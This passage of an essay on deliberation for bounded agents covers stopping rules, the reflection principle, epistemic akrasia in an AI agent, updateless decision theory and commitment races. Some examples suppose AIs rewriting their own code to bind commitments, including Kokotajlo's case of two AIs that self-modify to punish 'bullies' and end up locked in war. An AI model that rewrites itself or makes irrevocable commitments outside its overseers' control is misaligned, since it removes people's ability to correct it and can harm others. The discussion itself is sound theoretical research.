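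The economist Barton Lipman offered a solution in 1991. As Thorstad describes it, Lipman continued the series of problems beyond all the finite levels and proved that it converges to a limit, a single problem that includes the options from every level. A rational agent takes the best option in this limit problem, and whatever follows from that option is rational too. If the best option is to save the first sum that seems adequate, saving that sum is rational and further deliberation is not. Philippe Mongin later proved related results, in which the rational choice at every level above a certain point eventually leads to the same action.

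These results show that a best answer can exist despite the regress, but they are much less useful to an agent that has to find it. Thorstad objects that each further level takes rapidly increasing effort to solve and soon brings little benefit, so a problem with infinitely many levels has little to do with the one that a limited agent faces.

Another approach in artificial intelligence ends the regress at the design stage. The designer looks for the program that will do best on the available machine, counting the time it spends thinking and deciding whether to think, and then runs it. This helps less when an agent can rewrite its own code, because the agent is also the designer of its successor and must decide how long to spend on the design.

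In practice, agents use stopping rules that need so little effort to apply that nobody has to ask whether they are worthwhile. One is a time limit with a default action. Skyrms shows why even an agent that can think for free may need one. If more free information is always available, and the agent always collects it before choosing, it never acts. Good's theorem compares choosing now with choosing after looking, so it doesn't support looking forever and never choosing.

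A time limit also helps when deliberation keeps reversing itself. In one of Skyrms's examples, a demon has predicted which of two boxes the agent will take and put money in the other. Whenever the agent leans towards one box, that leaning is evidence that the money is in the other, so the agent keeps switching between them. Skyrms suggests that when time runs out, such an agent could choose at random, with probabilities that match how far it leans towards each box at that moment.

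Hay and colleagues used the board game Go to test a rule based on the value of computation. Their program picked moves by simulating games. It stopped when an upper bound on the value of another simulation fell below a fixed threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with a budget of 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against a version that used a standard method for allocating simulations. Its advantage was smaller with very small or very large budgets. The researchers found the threshold by trial and error in Go, so a program facing an unfamiliar task would not have it.

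*Satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means taking the first option that is good enough. In Thorstad's example, a conference visitor wants a hotel room for under $150, within five miles, with at least three stars and breakfast included. The visitor checks hotels one by one and books the first that qualifies. This saves a lot of time, but the visitor may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a mediocre one for almost $150. Thorstad argues for assessing the rule and the booking separately, because a sensible rule can lead to a poor decision.

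### Agents that learn when to think

An agent may not have to calculate the value of thinking if experience can teach it when to think. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and comes to favour those that lead to reward. Some language models trained this way have learned to write out reasoning before answering, although the reasoning earns no reward by itself. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, worked out when this should happen.

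They began with a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward, and added thought states and thought actions. A thought action changes the agent's thought state but earns no reward and leaves the world unchanged. It takes a time step, though, and the agent discounts later rewards, for example by multiplying them by 0.9 for each step of delay. At that rate, perfect analysis of plan B would be worthwhile if it took one step (0.9 × 80 = 72) or two (64.8), but if it took three (58.3), the agent would do better to take plan A immediately (60).

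Hanna and Corrado proved that an optimal policy in this model never thinks. If a policy had the agent think before acting, the agent could have taken the same action immediately and received the same rewards sooner, so the policy would not be optimal. An optimal policy already contains the best action for every state, so the agent has nothing to learn by thinking. The agent in ordinary probability theory gains nothing from analysis for much the same reason.

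Thinking can therefore help only while the policy is still imperfect. Hanna and Corrado showed that when a learning agent improves its policy, it replaces an action with a thought only if its existing policy earns more from the new thought state than from the old one. Their example is a corridor of ten positions with a reward at the right-hand end. The agent starts with two thought states, one in which it walks left and one in which it walks right. After one round of improvement, it switches to the second thought state and then walks to the reward. After four rounds it no longer switches when it is near the reward, and after ten it never switches at all. At every stage it stops thinking when another thought would not make up for the delay, as Russell and Wefald recommend. But it doesn't have to estimate the value of each thought before having it, so it avoids the regress.

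For thinking to emerge, then, the agent must already have some useful behaviour that a thought can trigger. To test whether language models meet this condition, Hanna and Corrado asked eleven of them to add five four-digit numbers. When the models had to answer directly, none got more than 7.2% of the sums right. When the prompt also included the intermediate totals, leaving only one addition to do, they got between 28.5% and 96.1% right. The experiment shows that the right thoughts help these models, but not that the models would produce those thoughts themselves.

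A second experiment used a five-by-five grid. Hanna and Corrado first trained a network to imitate an agent that output the letter A when it set off for the lower right corner and B when it set off for the upper left. They then rewarded the network for a new task, visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. A network that could still output the letters learned this much faster than one that could not, and networks without the earlier training never learned it. A trained agent output A, walked to the lower right, output B and walked to the upper left.

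The network that could not output letters eventually learned to use moves on the grid instead. After two or three moves downwards, it tended to continue to the lower right corner, so a few steps could trigger the behaviour that the other network triggered with a thought.

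## When an agent should distrust its future conclusions

Perfect analysis of plan B was worth 20 to the agent because its later self was sure to be right. An agent that has made mistakes before can't assume this. It has to decide now how much weight to give a conclusion it hasn't reached yet.

### Treating a later self as an expert

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for such cases, the reflection principle. On the supposition that you will later give a claim probability p, you should give it probability p now:

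P_now(claim | P_later(claim) = p) = p

Skyrms's condition M has the same form. Someone who obeys the principle treats their later self as an expert on everything, which is sometimes a serious mistake. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sorts the counterexamples into six types. In the best known, from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know that you are about to take LSQ, the principle requires you to be 99% sure already, but taking the drug is no evidence that you can fly.

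In William Talbott's counterexample, your later self reasons well but has forgotten evidence you have now. You are eating spaghetti for dinner, and you expect to forget this and remember only that you have spaghetti one evening in ten. Your later self will therefore reasonably give a 10% chance to your having eaten spaghetti tonight, but you shouldn't adopt that figure while you can see what you are eating. A program that overwrites its early findings to make room for new ones has the same problem, since it may know less after an hour of thinking than after ten minutes.

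Van Fraassen (1995) remarked that the critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the Sirens.

The principle has an argument behind it, though. If you sensibly refuse to trust your drugged self, a bookmaker can take your money. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether you take LSQ, and you now think that you would have a 1% chance of flying if you took it. The bookmaker offers you three deals:

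- Now, the bookmaker pays you 1 cent for a ticket that you must honour with $1 if you can fly. The sale is void if you don't take the drug.
- Also now, the bookmaker bets you 49 cents at even odds that you won't take the drug.
- If you do take it, the bookmaker sells the ticket back to you for 99 cents.

Each deal looks fair to you when you accept it. If you don't take the drug, you lose the 49-cent bet. If you do, you win that bet but lose 98 cents on the ticket. You lose 49 cents either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and many regard anyone who would accept one as incoherent.

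Briggs thinks this Dutch book exposes self-doubt rather than incoherence. Believing both a claim and its negation is incoherent because the two can't both be true, but someone who merely believes that they hold two such beliefs may be right about themselves. Similarly, you lose to the bookmaker because you may become irrational, which your present beliefs allow for. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) questions whether the loss is certain, arguing that the Dutch book argument depends on dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without those assumptions, someone who violates the principle but updates correctly on evidence faces no sure loss, while someone who updates in any other way still does.

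Spohn (2023) notes that the principle is now well known to hold only under restrictions. Briggs proves a version for agents who are certain that they will update correctly and that the evidence they update on will be true. Simon Huttegger defends the principle for agents who regard the coming change in their beliefs as genuine learning, which excludes changes caused by taking LSQ or forgetting a dinner.

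These restrictions don't help an agent with even a slight doubt about itself, so Briggs adds a version with a correction:

P_now(claim | P_later(claim) = p) = p − D

Here D is how much too high the agent expects p to be, on average, compared with the probability it would have reached by updating correctly on true evidence. In one example, a magician who can talk you into anything is going to tell you how a coin landed. You are 90% sure that the magician knows, and if not, the magician will guess. You will end up certain that the report is true, but you should now give it a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%, so D is 5 points. With LSQ, D is almost all of the 99 points.

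The size of D can determine which of the two plans the agent should take. Suppose the agent expects to become 80% sure that plan B works. If it thinks that figure would be 15 points too high, it should treat it as 65% and still take plan B. If it thinks the figure would be 25 points too high, it should treat it as 55% and take plan A. But Briggs's formula follows from the rules of probability alone, so the agent must find the size of D some other way.

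### How often the analysis can be wrong

Suppose the analysis gives the wrong verdict on plan B with probability r, whether or not the plan would work. A later self that follows the verdict blindly gets 80 on average when the analysis is right and 30 when it is wrong:

(1 − r) × 80 + r × 30 = 80 − 50r

Acting at once is worth 60. If the analysis lowers the value of the outcome by 5, thinking first is better only when 75 − 50r is more than 60, so r must be below 0.3.

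A later self that knows r can do better by treating the verdict as evidence. If the verdict is that plan B works, the chance that it really does is 1 − r. Plan B is then worth 100(1 − r), which beats plan A only if r is below 0.4. If the verdict is that plan B fails, it still has a chance r of working, and it beats plan A only if r is above 0.6. Before the cost of the analysis, the averages are:

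| Error rate r | Follows the verdict | Discounts for r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 70 |
| 1 | 30 | 80 |

The later self that discounts the verdict never gets less than 60, because it can always ignore the verdict and take plan A. Good's theorem applies here too, with an unreliable calculation as the evidence. An analysis that is always wrong is as useful as a perfect one to someone who knows to reverse it. Thinking uses up 5 points whatever the later self does with the verdict, so the present agent should think only if r is below 0.3 or above 0.7. It therefore needs some estimate of r before it starts.

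The later self also has to be right about r. If r is 0.5 but the later self believes it is 0.1, it will follow the verdict and average 55. LSQ makes people wrong about flying and also too confident to correct for the error. An agent that expects this kind of fault has to correct for it beforehand.

The error rate may also differ between problems. Suppose r is 0 on half of them and 0.6 on the other half. An agent that knows only the average, 0.3, gets 65 before the cost. An agent that can tell the two halves apart gets 80 on the first and 60 on the second, for an average of 70. So it can help an agent to know which of its conclusions are unreliable, as well as how many.

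### Letting the later self decide

An agent can be right to leave a decision to its later self even if it would not adopt that self's probabilities. Suppose that after the analysis, the later self will give plan B a 90% chance of working if it is going to work and a 20% chance if it is going to fail. The later self will then take plan B exactly when plan B works, so leaving the decision to it is worth 80, as much as perfect analysis. Yet the reflection principle fails here, because if the present agent supposes that it will later give plan B a 90% chance, it can infer that plan B is certain to work.

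The later self can't make the same inference if it is unsure what its own probability is. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call an expert modest if it is not certain that its opinions are the expert ones. They explain that nobody can satisfy the reflection principle while allowing that the expert might be modest. This is awkward for an agent that cannot fully survey its own thinking, because its later selves will probably be modest.

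A popular repair, New Reflection, has the agent adopt the opinions that an expert would hold after learning the expert's own opinions. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. For example, a later self might give plan B a 20% chance of working when it will work and an 80% chance when it will fail. This later self satisfies New Reflection because it could deduce the truth if it learned its own probability. But it hasn't learned that probability, so it will choose the wrong plan every time.

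Their own condition, total trust, lies between the two. It covers any quantity X, such as the payoff from plan B, and any threshold t:

E_now(X | E_later(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

If the agent supposes that its later self will estimate a quantity X at t or more, its own estimate of X under that supposition must also be at least t. Dorst and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when, whatever decision it faces, the agent expects a choice based on its later self's probabilities to turn out at least as well as one it makes now.

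The two plans show why an agent should not delegate a decision to a later self it does not trust. Let X be the payoff from plan B and let t be 60. Suppose the agent thinks plan B is worth only 50 in the cases where its later self values it at 60 or more. The later self would take plan B in those cases, but the agent would prefer plan A in all of them. It should therefore choose plan A now instead of leaving the decision open.

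Total trust leaves room for some overconfidence. In *Local Trust*, an adviser called Alice is overconfident when she is 75% sure, but you would still do better to let her decide than to decide for yourself, whatever the payoffs. This is possible because you must choose whether to delegate before you hear how sure she is. Suppose the agent's later self will be at 62%, 90% or 25% on plan B, and the plan really works in 55%, 95% and 25% of those cases. If the first two figures each come up a quarter of the time and the third comes up half the time, delegating is worth

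0.25 × 55 + 0.25 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 67.5

The later self loses 5 by wrongly taking plan B when it is at 62%, but gains 35 when it is at 90%. The present agent would do even better if it could see the later self's percentage and overrule the choice.

Trust can also be limited to a subject. You might trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not, in an example from Dorst and colleagues, about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. A chess program could likewise let its later self choose the opening without trusting it on whether to rewrite the program. (Logical inductors, an idealised kind of reasoner that assigns probabilities to unfinished calculations, come to trust their future selves in a related sense.)

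### Warnings about one's own reasoning

Sometimes an agent gets a reason to doubt a conclusion only after reaching it. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, imagines an AI agent that examines a software library and correctly concludes that the library has a security hole. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, though it can't point to a mistake. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent still believes the hole exists. Holding a belief while also believing that it isn't justified is called *epistemic akrasia*.

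Many philosophers consider this combination irrational, but they disagree about which part the agent should give up. Some think the warning removes the agent's justification for its conclusion, even though the reasoning was sound. Others think a misleading warning can't make it rational to reject a sound inference, so the agent should give up its self-assessment instead. A third group thinks the agent may rationally keep both.

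Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who belongs to the third group, gives a practical argument for heeding warnings. She points out that people can't normally tell accurate warnings from misleading ones, so they can only make a habit of heeding warnings or a habit of ignoring them. Heeding them is better if most of them are accurate. Agolli accepts this argument for an agent that cannot tell the difference, but gives an example of one that can.

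In the example, an agent has reached a thousand conclusions and received a warning about every one. In 900 cases the reasoning was defective, and in 100 it was sound. Keeping a well-founded conclusion earns one point, keeping an ill-founded one costs one point, and giving up a conclusion scores zero. The agent also has an internal signal, perhaps a feeling of confidence, that is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the defective ones. Its policies score as follows:

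- give up every conclusion: 0
- keep every conclusion: 100 − 900 = −800
- keep a conclusion only when the signal is present: 95 − 45 = 50

For this to work, the signal must be more than nine times as likely to accompany sound reasoning as defective reasoning, because defective cases outnumber sound ones by nine to one. Here it is 19 times as likely. The result also depends on the stakes. If keeping an ill-founded conclusion lost the agent three points, following the signal would score 95 − 135 = −40, and the agent should obey every warning.

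The agent becomes akratic if its self-assessment has no access to the signal. Agolli supposes that the self-assessment relies on something else, such as a fallible check of the contested inference, and is correct in 920 of the thousand cases. The agent keeps 140 conclusions because of the signal, and its self-assessment rejects 101 of them. But 57 of those 101 are well-founded, so the self-assessment is wrong in more than half of the cases where its veto would change anything, even though it is right in 92% of cases overall. Letting it veto those conclusions would lower the score from 50 to 37.

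The agent shouldn't ignore its self-assessment either. Of the conclusions it keeps, 44 in 101 of those it rejects are ill-founded, compared with 1 in 39 of those it approves. Suppose the agent is about to report its conclusions to others, and it loses 1 point for reporting an ill-founded conclusion and 0.2 points for each check. Then it should check the rejected conclusions before reporting them and report the approved ones without a check. The agent can keep believing a conclusion while treating its own criticism as a reason to verify it before anyone acts on it.

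Agolli chose all the numbers, so they show only that such an agent is possible. Agolli also cites suggestive evidence from language models. Orgad and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect a model's errors from its internal states. On one set of questions, a classifier scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. So the model contained some information about its errors that its own assessments did not use. But bad reasoning can still produce a true answer. Agolli knows of no study that has measured a signal of sound reasoning, and the argument also depends on that signal guiding what the model keeps after a credible warning.

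### Doubts about reflection itself

Hilary Kornblith's *On Reflection* (2012) casts doubt on the practice of examining one's own beliefs and the reasons for them. (This sense of "reflection" is unrelated to van Fraassen's principle.) Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, finds two arguments in the book.

One objection is that we can't check our reasons because we don't know what they are. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers judged the quality of stockings and chose those at the right-hand end of the row four times as often as those at the left. When asked why, they talked about the knit and the weave. Ambardekar replies that we can improve on a belief without knowing why we came to hold it. A detective who suspects the butler can go through the evidence again and see that it points to the businessman, without ever finding out what led to the original suspicion.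 This seems right, and it applies to machines too. A chess program can search a position again without any record of why it first rated the knight move highly.

Kornblith's other argument is harder to answer. People look for evidence that favours what they already believe, remember it better and examine it less critically. A second look therefore tends to confirm their first view and make them more confident in it. An agent with this habit would always approve its original choice of plan A, so it would lose 5 by doing the analysis and gain nothing.

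For the sake of argument, Ambardekar grants all this about people who reflect alone, and claims only that reflecting with others can work better. Trouche and colleagues showed participants their own arguments as if someone else had made them. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument, and they were more likely to do so if it was invalid. On a well-known test of three short puzzles, 83% of people working alone get at least one wrong, while groups of three or more reportedly get them all right. But Ambardekar does not argue that group discussion is reliable overall, and notes that deep disagreements can make people more stubborn.

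This reply is little help to an agent deciding whether to think for another minute by itself. The agent could try to imitate a group by showing its argument to a copy of itself without saying where the argument came from. That might remove a bias towards its own work, but the copy would have the same blind spots. In the earlier example of two rough checks on plan B, the second check was useful only because its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Agolli cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which language models of the time reviewed their own answers without outside feedback and changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

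Still, Kornblith's evidence is about humans, and mostly about beliefs they have some wish to keep. It is a reason to measure how good an agent's conclusions are after further thought, but we can't use it to predict the result for a chess program.

### What an agent would need to know about its record

To estimate r, an agent needs a record of its past conclusions and how they turned out. It has to check those conclusions against something independent of the reasoning that produced them, such as the result of the game or what happened when it tried plan B. Running the same analysis again isn't enough, because an analysis with a consistent fault would repeat the same error.

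The record must also cover the right cases. A chess program might choose well in 95% of positions because the best move is usually obvious. This figure is little help in deciding whether to trust the program when another minute of thought changes its choice. That decision requires a record of how often such changes have been improvements. Agolli similarly requires defenders of a veto to show that the self-assessment is reliable on the conclusions that the agent would otherwise keep.

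An agent can't tell whether to veto the conclusions its self-assessment rejects just by counting how often it disagrees with itself. Agolli describes two groups of a thousand cases in which an agent keeps 140 conclusions against its own self-assessment. In the first group, 95 of the 140 are well-founded, and vetoing them all would lower the score from 50 to 0. In the second, only 45 are well-founded, and vetoing them all would raise the score from −50 to 0. Training the agent to agree with itself wouldn't help either, since it could learn to approve whatever it already believed.

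Some cases in the record should show whether the agent reasoned well or was lucky. Agolli proposes tests that include true conclusions from defective reasoning and false conclusions from sound reasoning about misleading inputs. The warnings should vary in accuracy independently of how reliable or assertive their source is. The test cases should also be new to the system, because it may have already learned the answers to familiar ones.

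A short record can be enough. Suppose an agent initially treats every error rate as equally likely. After n analyses with k errors, its estimate of r is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With no record, the estimate is 0.5, which is too high to justify spending 5 on an analysis of plan B that it would follow blindly. After 20 analyses with 4 errors, the estimate is 5/22, or about 0.23, and the analysis is worth doing. The true rate might still be above 0.3, but the expected payoff is linear in r, so this choice depends only on the mean of the agent's distribution over r.

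With a short record, however, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. Two correct analyses in a row would bring this agent's estimate down to 0.25, while an agent that began by assuming it was less reliable would need many more. An agent that refuses to think until it has a good record will never acquire one. To build a record, it may have to carry out a few analyses that don't look worthwhile, preferably on problems where little is at stake and it will soon find out whether it was right.

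## When to commit to a policy before thinking further

An agent with no errors on its record could still have a reason to settle some choices before it thinks. For example, the chess player whose opponent had read its code won more games by sticking to its planned counterattack than by reconsidering at the board. In that case, the problem with reconsidering began with a move by the opponent, but it can also begin when an agent merely finishes a calculation.

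### An offer about a digit of pi

Suppose that a predictor, which is very good at working out what agents will do, makes an agent an offer about the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor will ask the agent for 100. If it is odd, the predictor will give the agent 10,000, provided the agent would have paid the 100 in the even case. The agent has not computed the digit and thinks it equally likely to be even or odd. A policy of paying is therefore worth

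0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

Suppose the agent computes the digit before it settles on a policy, and finds that it is 8. The predictor asks for the 100. The agent correctly reasons that it will get nothing in return, so it refuses. But an agent that refuses whenever it finds an even digit would not have received the 10,000 for an odd one either, so it averages 0. Although the calculation was free and correct, doing it before choosing a policy lowered the agent's average payoff by 4,950. This does not contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that getting information does not change how well each plan turns out. Here the payment depends on what the agent would do after computing the digit.

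Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, adapted this case from an older one in which the predictor tosses a coin. Many people feel that a coin could have landed differently but that a digit of pi could not have been different. Nesov thinks this intuition is false, because an agent that has not yet calculated the digit is in the same position as one that has not yet seen the coin.

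The predictor need not be perfect. If its forecasts are right with probability q, paying is worth 5,000q − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q), so paying is better when q is above 50.5%. How the digit is chosen matters more than the predictor's accuracy, because a predictor that looked up the digits first and made offers only about even ones could collect 100 from the agent every time. When a reader raised this, Nesov stipulated that the predictor's decision to make the offer does not depend on the digit.

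It is less clear how the predictor can find out what the agent would do with an even digit when the digit is odd. Suppose an agent pays only if it computes an odd digit. A predictor that ran this agent's program unchanged would see it pay and would give it the 10,000, even though the agent would refuse to pay the 100 if the digit were even. Nesov's predictor instead finds the procedure in the agent's code that computes the digit, replaces the result with the opposite answer, and runs the rest. The edited agent refuses, so the real one gets nothing.

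Some readers objected that there is no fact about what an agent would do if an odd digit were even, just as there is none about what it would do if the number 1 were even. They concluded that the answer depends on how the predictor does the editing. Nesov replied that an agent's knowledge of one remote digit is fairly easy to locate because it comes from a single procedure, while its knowledge that 1 is odd affects much of its thinking. A comment under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* adds that the question makes no sense if the agent is supposed to have verified the digit itself, because it would have found that the digit is odd.

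This objection seems right about some versions of the offer, but the predictor can avoid it by choosing the digit's position at random. Then it can test the agent on a digit that really is even, and let the agent check it as carefully as it likes. The agent still does better if it decides before it starts computing that it will pay.

### Choosing from an earlier state of knowledge

*Updateless choice* means picking the policy that looks best given only what the agent knew earlier, then following it in the current situation. Let P₀ be the agent's earlier probabilities for world states s, and let e be what it has learned since.

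- Ordinary choice: take the action a with the highest Σ P₀(s | e) U(a, s).
- Updateless choice: find the policy π with the highest Σ P₀(s) U(π, s), then take the action π(e).

An updateless agent can still learn and use what it learns, because a policy can prescribe different actions for different findings. With plans A and B, for example, it analyses plan B first, like any other agent. The two rules can lead to different actions when the result in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another, as with the predictor's offer. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, described the step from choosing actions to choosing policies as one of two recent insights that pointed the way forward for decision theory.

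An agent that chooses in the ordinary way has a motive to stop doing so. Suppose that, before it computes the digit, someone offers to rewrite it so that it will pay in the even case. The agent values this rewrite at 4,950, so it is not reflectively stable. An agent that uses what philosophers call *sophisticated choice* foresees its own later refusal and plans around it. It never breaks a plan, because it makes only plans that it expects to keep. But it too would rewrite itself if it could, as Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, pointed out in the discussion of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024).

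The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a related case in 1983, the toxin puzzle. A billionaire will give you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. If you have the intention, the money arrives in the morning, and you are then free not to drink. You can foresee at midnight that you will have no reason to drink by the afternoon, so Kavka doubted that you could form the intention. He ruled out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant it, but an agent that can rewrite its code could implant the intention in itself. It would then receive the money, drink the toxin and be ill for a day.

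Kavka's puzzle involves no calculation, so the later self differs from the earlier one only in when it chooses. Drinking the toxin is also easier to accept than paying the predictor. The drinker already has the million, while the agent that pays 100 because a digit of pi is even gets nothing in return and never could have, since that digit was always even. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, suggests that such choices look less absurd if we describe them as cooperation with one's past self, though the recommendations stay the same.

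### How early the earlier state should be

When the uncertainty is about a coin toss, the obvious earlier state from which to choose a policy is the one before the toss. No earlier state is as obvious for a digit of pi. The agent was ignorant of the digit only because it had not calculated it, and at some point it had not done any other calculation either.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* illustrates the difficulty using an AI that writes a successor. The AI cannot compute the millionth digit of pi, but its successor will be able to. The predictor will make its offer to the successor, and the AI will receive the winnings. The AI only has to decide whether the successor should pay if asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins 10,000 if the digit is odd and loses 100 if it is even. The AI accepts, so the successor must pay when asked, even if it finds it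 as obvious that the digit is even as that 2 + 2 = 4. Consistency therefore seems to require the agent to act on its early probabilities about mathematics forever, even after it learns which of them were wrong.

In one of Demski's examples, the earlier state would have to come before the agent knew that it existed. Someone builds an agent to plant flowers, examines its code, and runs it only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. Once it is running, it can skip the planting and still have the benefit of existing. To choose planting by the updateless rule, it must evaluate the policy as if it did not yet know whether anyone would run it.

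In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski (2019) describes the general problem for updateless decision theory (UDT) as "thinking longer is a kind of updating". An agent that ignored all its thinking could not work out which policy was best. An agent therefore has to think for some time before committing to one, and UDT does not determine how long.

### Think briefly, fix a policy, think on

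Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, offered a workable compromise. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time to get probabilities for the results of calculations it has not finished. It uses these rough beliefs to choose a policy, a program that takes the beliefs the inductor will reach after a much longer run and returns an action. The agent then completes the long run and takes the action the program returns. Its later thinking can be as thorough as it likes, but its early beliefs determine how it uses that thinking.

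If the digit of pi is too hard to compute in the short run, the agent chooses a policy of paying and keeps to it when it learns the digit. Its early beliefs needn't be very good, because paying is worth more than refusing as long as the agent thinks the chance of an odd digit is more than 1 in 101.

Committing to a policy early also helps an agent that is cleverer than the predictor it faces. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box containing a small sum. Suppose the agent can think for longer than the predictor and work out exactly what is in the closed box. It then has no reason to leave the small sum behind. The predictor can't follow the agent's whole calculation, but it can learn that agents of this kind take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent can get the large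 sum if it commits to taking only the closed box early enough for the predictor to follow that part of its reasoning.

An agent that fixes its policy early will sometimes choose to refuse payment. Suppose a predictor sends a person a letter if exactly one of these is true: a disaster has struck them, or they will pay on receiving the letter. If disasters strike 1% of people, an agent with a policy of paying gets the letter in the 99% of cases without a disaster, and pays every time. An agent with a policy of refusing gets it only in the 1% of cases with a disaster. Disasters are equally common under both policies, so Demski's agent chooses to refuse.

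The weak point is the deadline. If the digit takes twenty minutes to compute and the agent fixes its policy after thirty, it will already know the answer and will average 0. Fixing the policy after five minutes would earn the 4,950 on this digit, but not on one that takes two minutes. An earlier deadline covers more cases, but the agent then has to choose its policy with cruder beliefs.

The cost of crude beliefs is easy to underestimate from the pi case, where almost any beliefs will do. Suppose that 99 in 100 of those who make the offer are frauds, who always announce an even digit and never pay out. An agent that fixed its policy after a second's thought, and guessed that half of them were honest, would resolve to pay whoever asked. It would gain 4,950 on average from an honest predictor and lose 100 to every fraud:

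0.01 × 4,950 − 0.99 × 100 = −49.5

With a few more minutes, the agent might have thought of a better policy, which is to investigate the predictor first and, if it is honest, pay regardless of the digit. Under this policy, the agent acts on what it later learns about the predictor but ignores what it later learns about pi. To choose this policy, the agent must already understand which of its future findings to act on.

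Demski notes that logical inductors have essentially no guarantees on their beliefs after a short time, and that early beliefs should at least reflect how poor they are. An agent that knows this can choose a policy of thinking longer before committing to anything. One reader suggested using a still earlier state to choose how to use the early one, but then the agent needs a deadline for that state too. Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how to set the deadline. The agent is also locked into the policy it chooses. That policy might be a program that searches for better policies and imitates them, but nothing ensures this.

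### Races to commit first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, since the other can only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents which choose purely by expected consequences will often gain by committing before they have learned much about each other, because such an agent gives in to any commitment it learns of before making its own. The outcome depends on the order in which they learn about each other, which need not match the order in which they commit in clock time. An agent that can alter its own code can also make far more drastic commitments than a person can. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think for a little while and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone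 who bullies them. Their ideas of a fair division differ slightly, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war.

Kokotajlo argues that agents are under pressure to commit before they are capable enough to see this coming and choose something more sensible. The agents would collectively gain by learning more first, but each gains individually by committing early. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one, but admits to having resolved, on first hearing of updateless choice, to be updateless from then on. Kokotajlo was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

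Demski describes two updateless agents in a room as being in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each wants to choose its policy before the other does, but also wants to know how the other would respond to every policy it might choose. Choosing a whole policy is also harder than choosing one action, and the race leaves them less time to do it.

Soto concludes more broadly that even very intelligent agents cannot count on updateless choice to keep them out of such conflicts. An agent that lets its action depend on what it learns about another agent can respond well to whatever it finds, but the other agent may exploit this. Ignoring what it learns prevents that exploitation but risks conflict. Which is better depends on what other agents are like, and the agent has to judge this from its early beliefs. Agents that start with different beliefs will make incompatible commitments.

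Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents don't need to fear information. They can learn anything and still respond as their past self would have wanted, and nobody should be able to profit by punishing them for having learned it. Soto agreed that they can learn anything, but said the difficulty is deciding beforehand which actions should depend on what they learn. Greater intelligence doesn't obviously help either. As a Go program improves, it beats humans more easily but not copies of itself, and Soto thinks bargaining with equally clever agents is more like playing a copy.

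Another participant proposed that agents be updateless about observations but always act on the results of their own calculations. Thinking would then never put an agent at a disadvantage by its own standards, so it would have no reason to rush to commit. It would, however, turn down the offer about pi. The proposer was happy to accept this because such offers must be rare. Soto granted that nobody is likely to meet that exact offer, but thinks that bargaining may create many situations with the same structure, and that agents who follow the proposal might lose to others who don't. I don't expect either side to settle this by argument alone, since it depends on which other agents there are.

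### Commitments that an agent can revise

A commitment is most dangerous when the agent making it has not thought of some important possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) examines this in a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. Alice loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves while the predictor drives straight, and nothing if only the predictor swerves. The predictor foresees her policy and picks its best response. If her policy is to drive straight whatever it does, it swerves and she loses nothing. If her policy is to swerve when she sees it drive straight, it drives straight and she loses 1, so she commits to driving straight.

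Then the predictor drives straight at her. She had believed this was impossible, and it now occurs to her that some predictors might be crazy and never swerve. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the new idea and crashes. An *open-minded* agent asks what probability p it should have given to a crazy predictor at the start, if it had thought of one, and switches to the policy that would have been best at that point. Driving on would have been worth −10p and swerving −1, so an open-minded Alice swerves if p is above 1/10.

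Alice still chooses by the updateless rule. A normal predictor would have swerved for a driver committed to driving on, so she can tell that this one is crazy. An agent that chose in the ordinary way would now swerve. But if Alice decides that p should have been 5%, driving on was worth −0.5 at the outset, so she drives on even though she is certain to crash.

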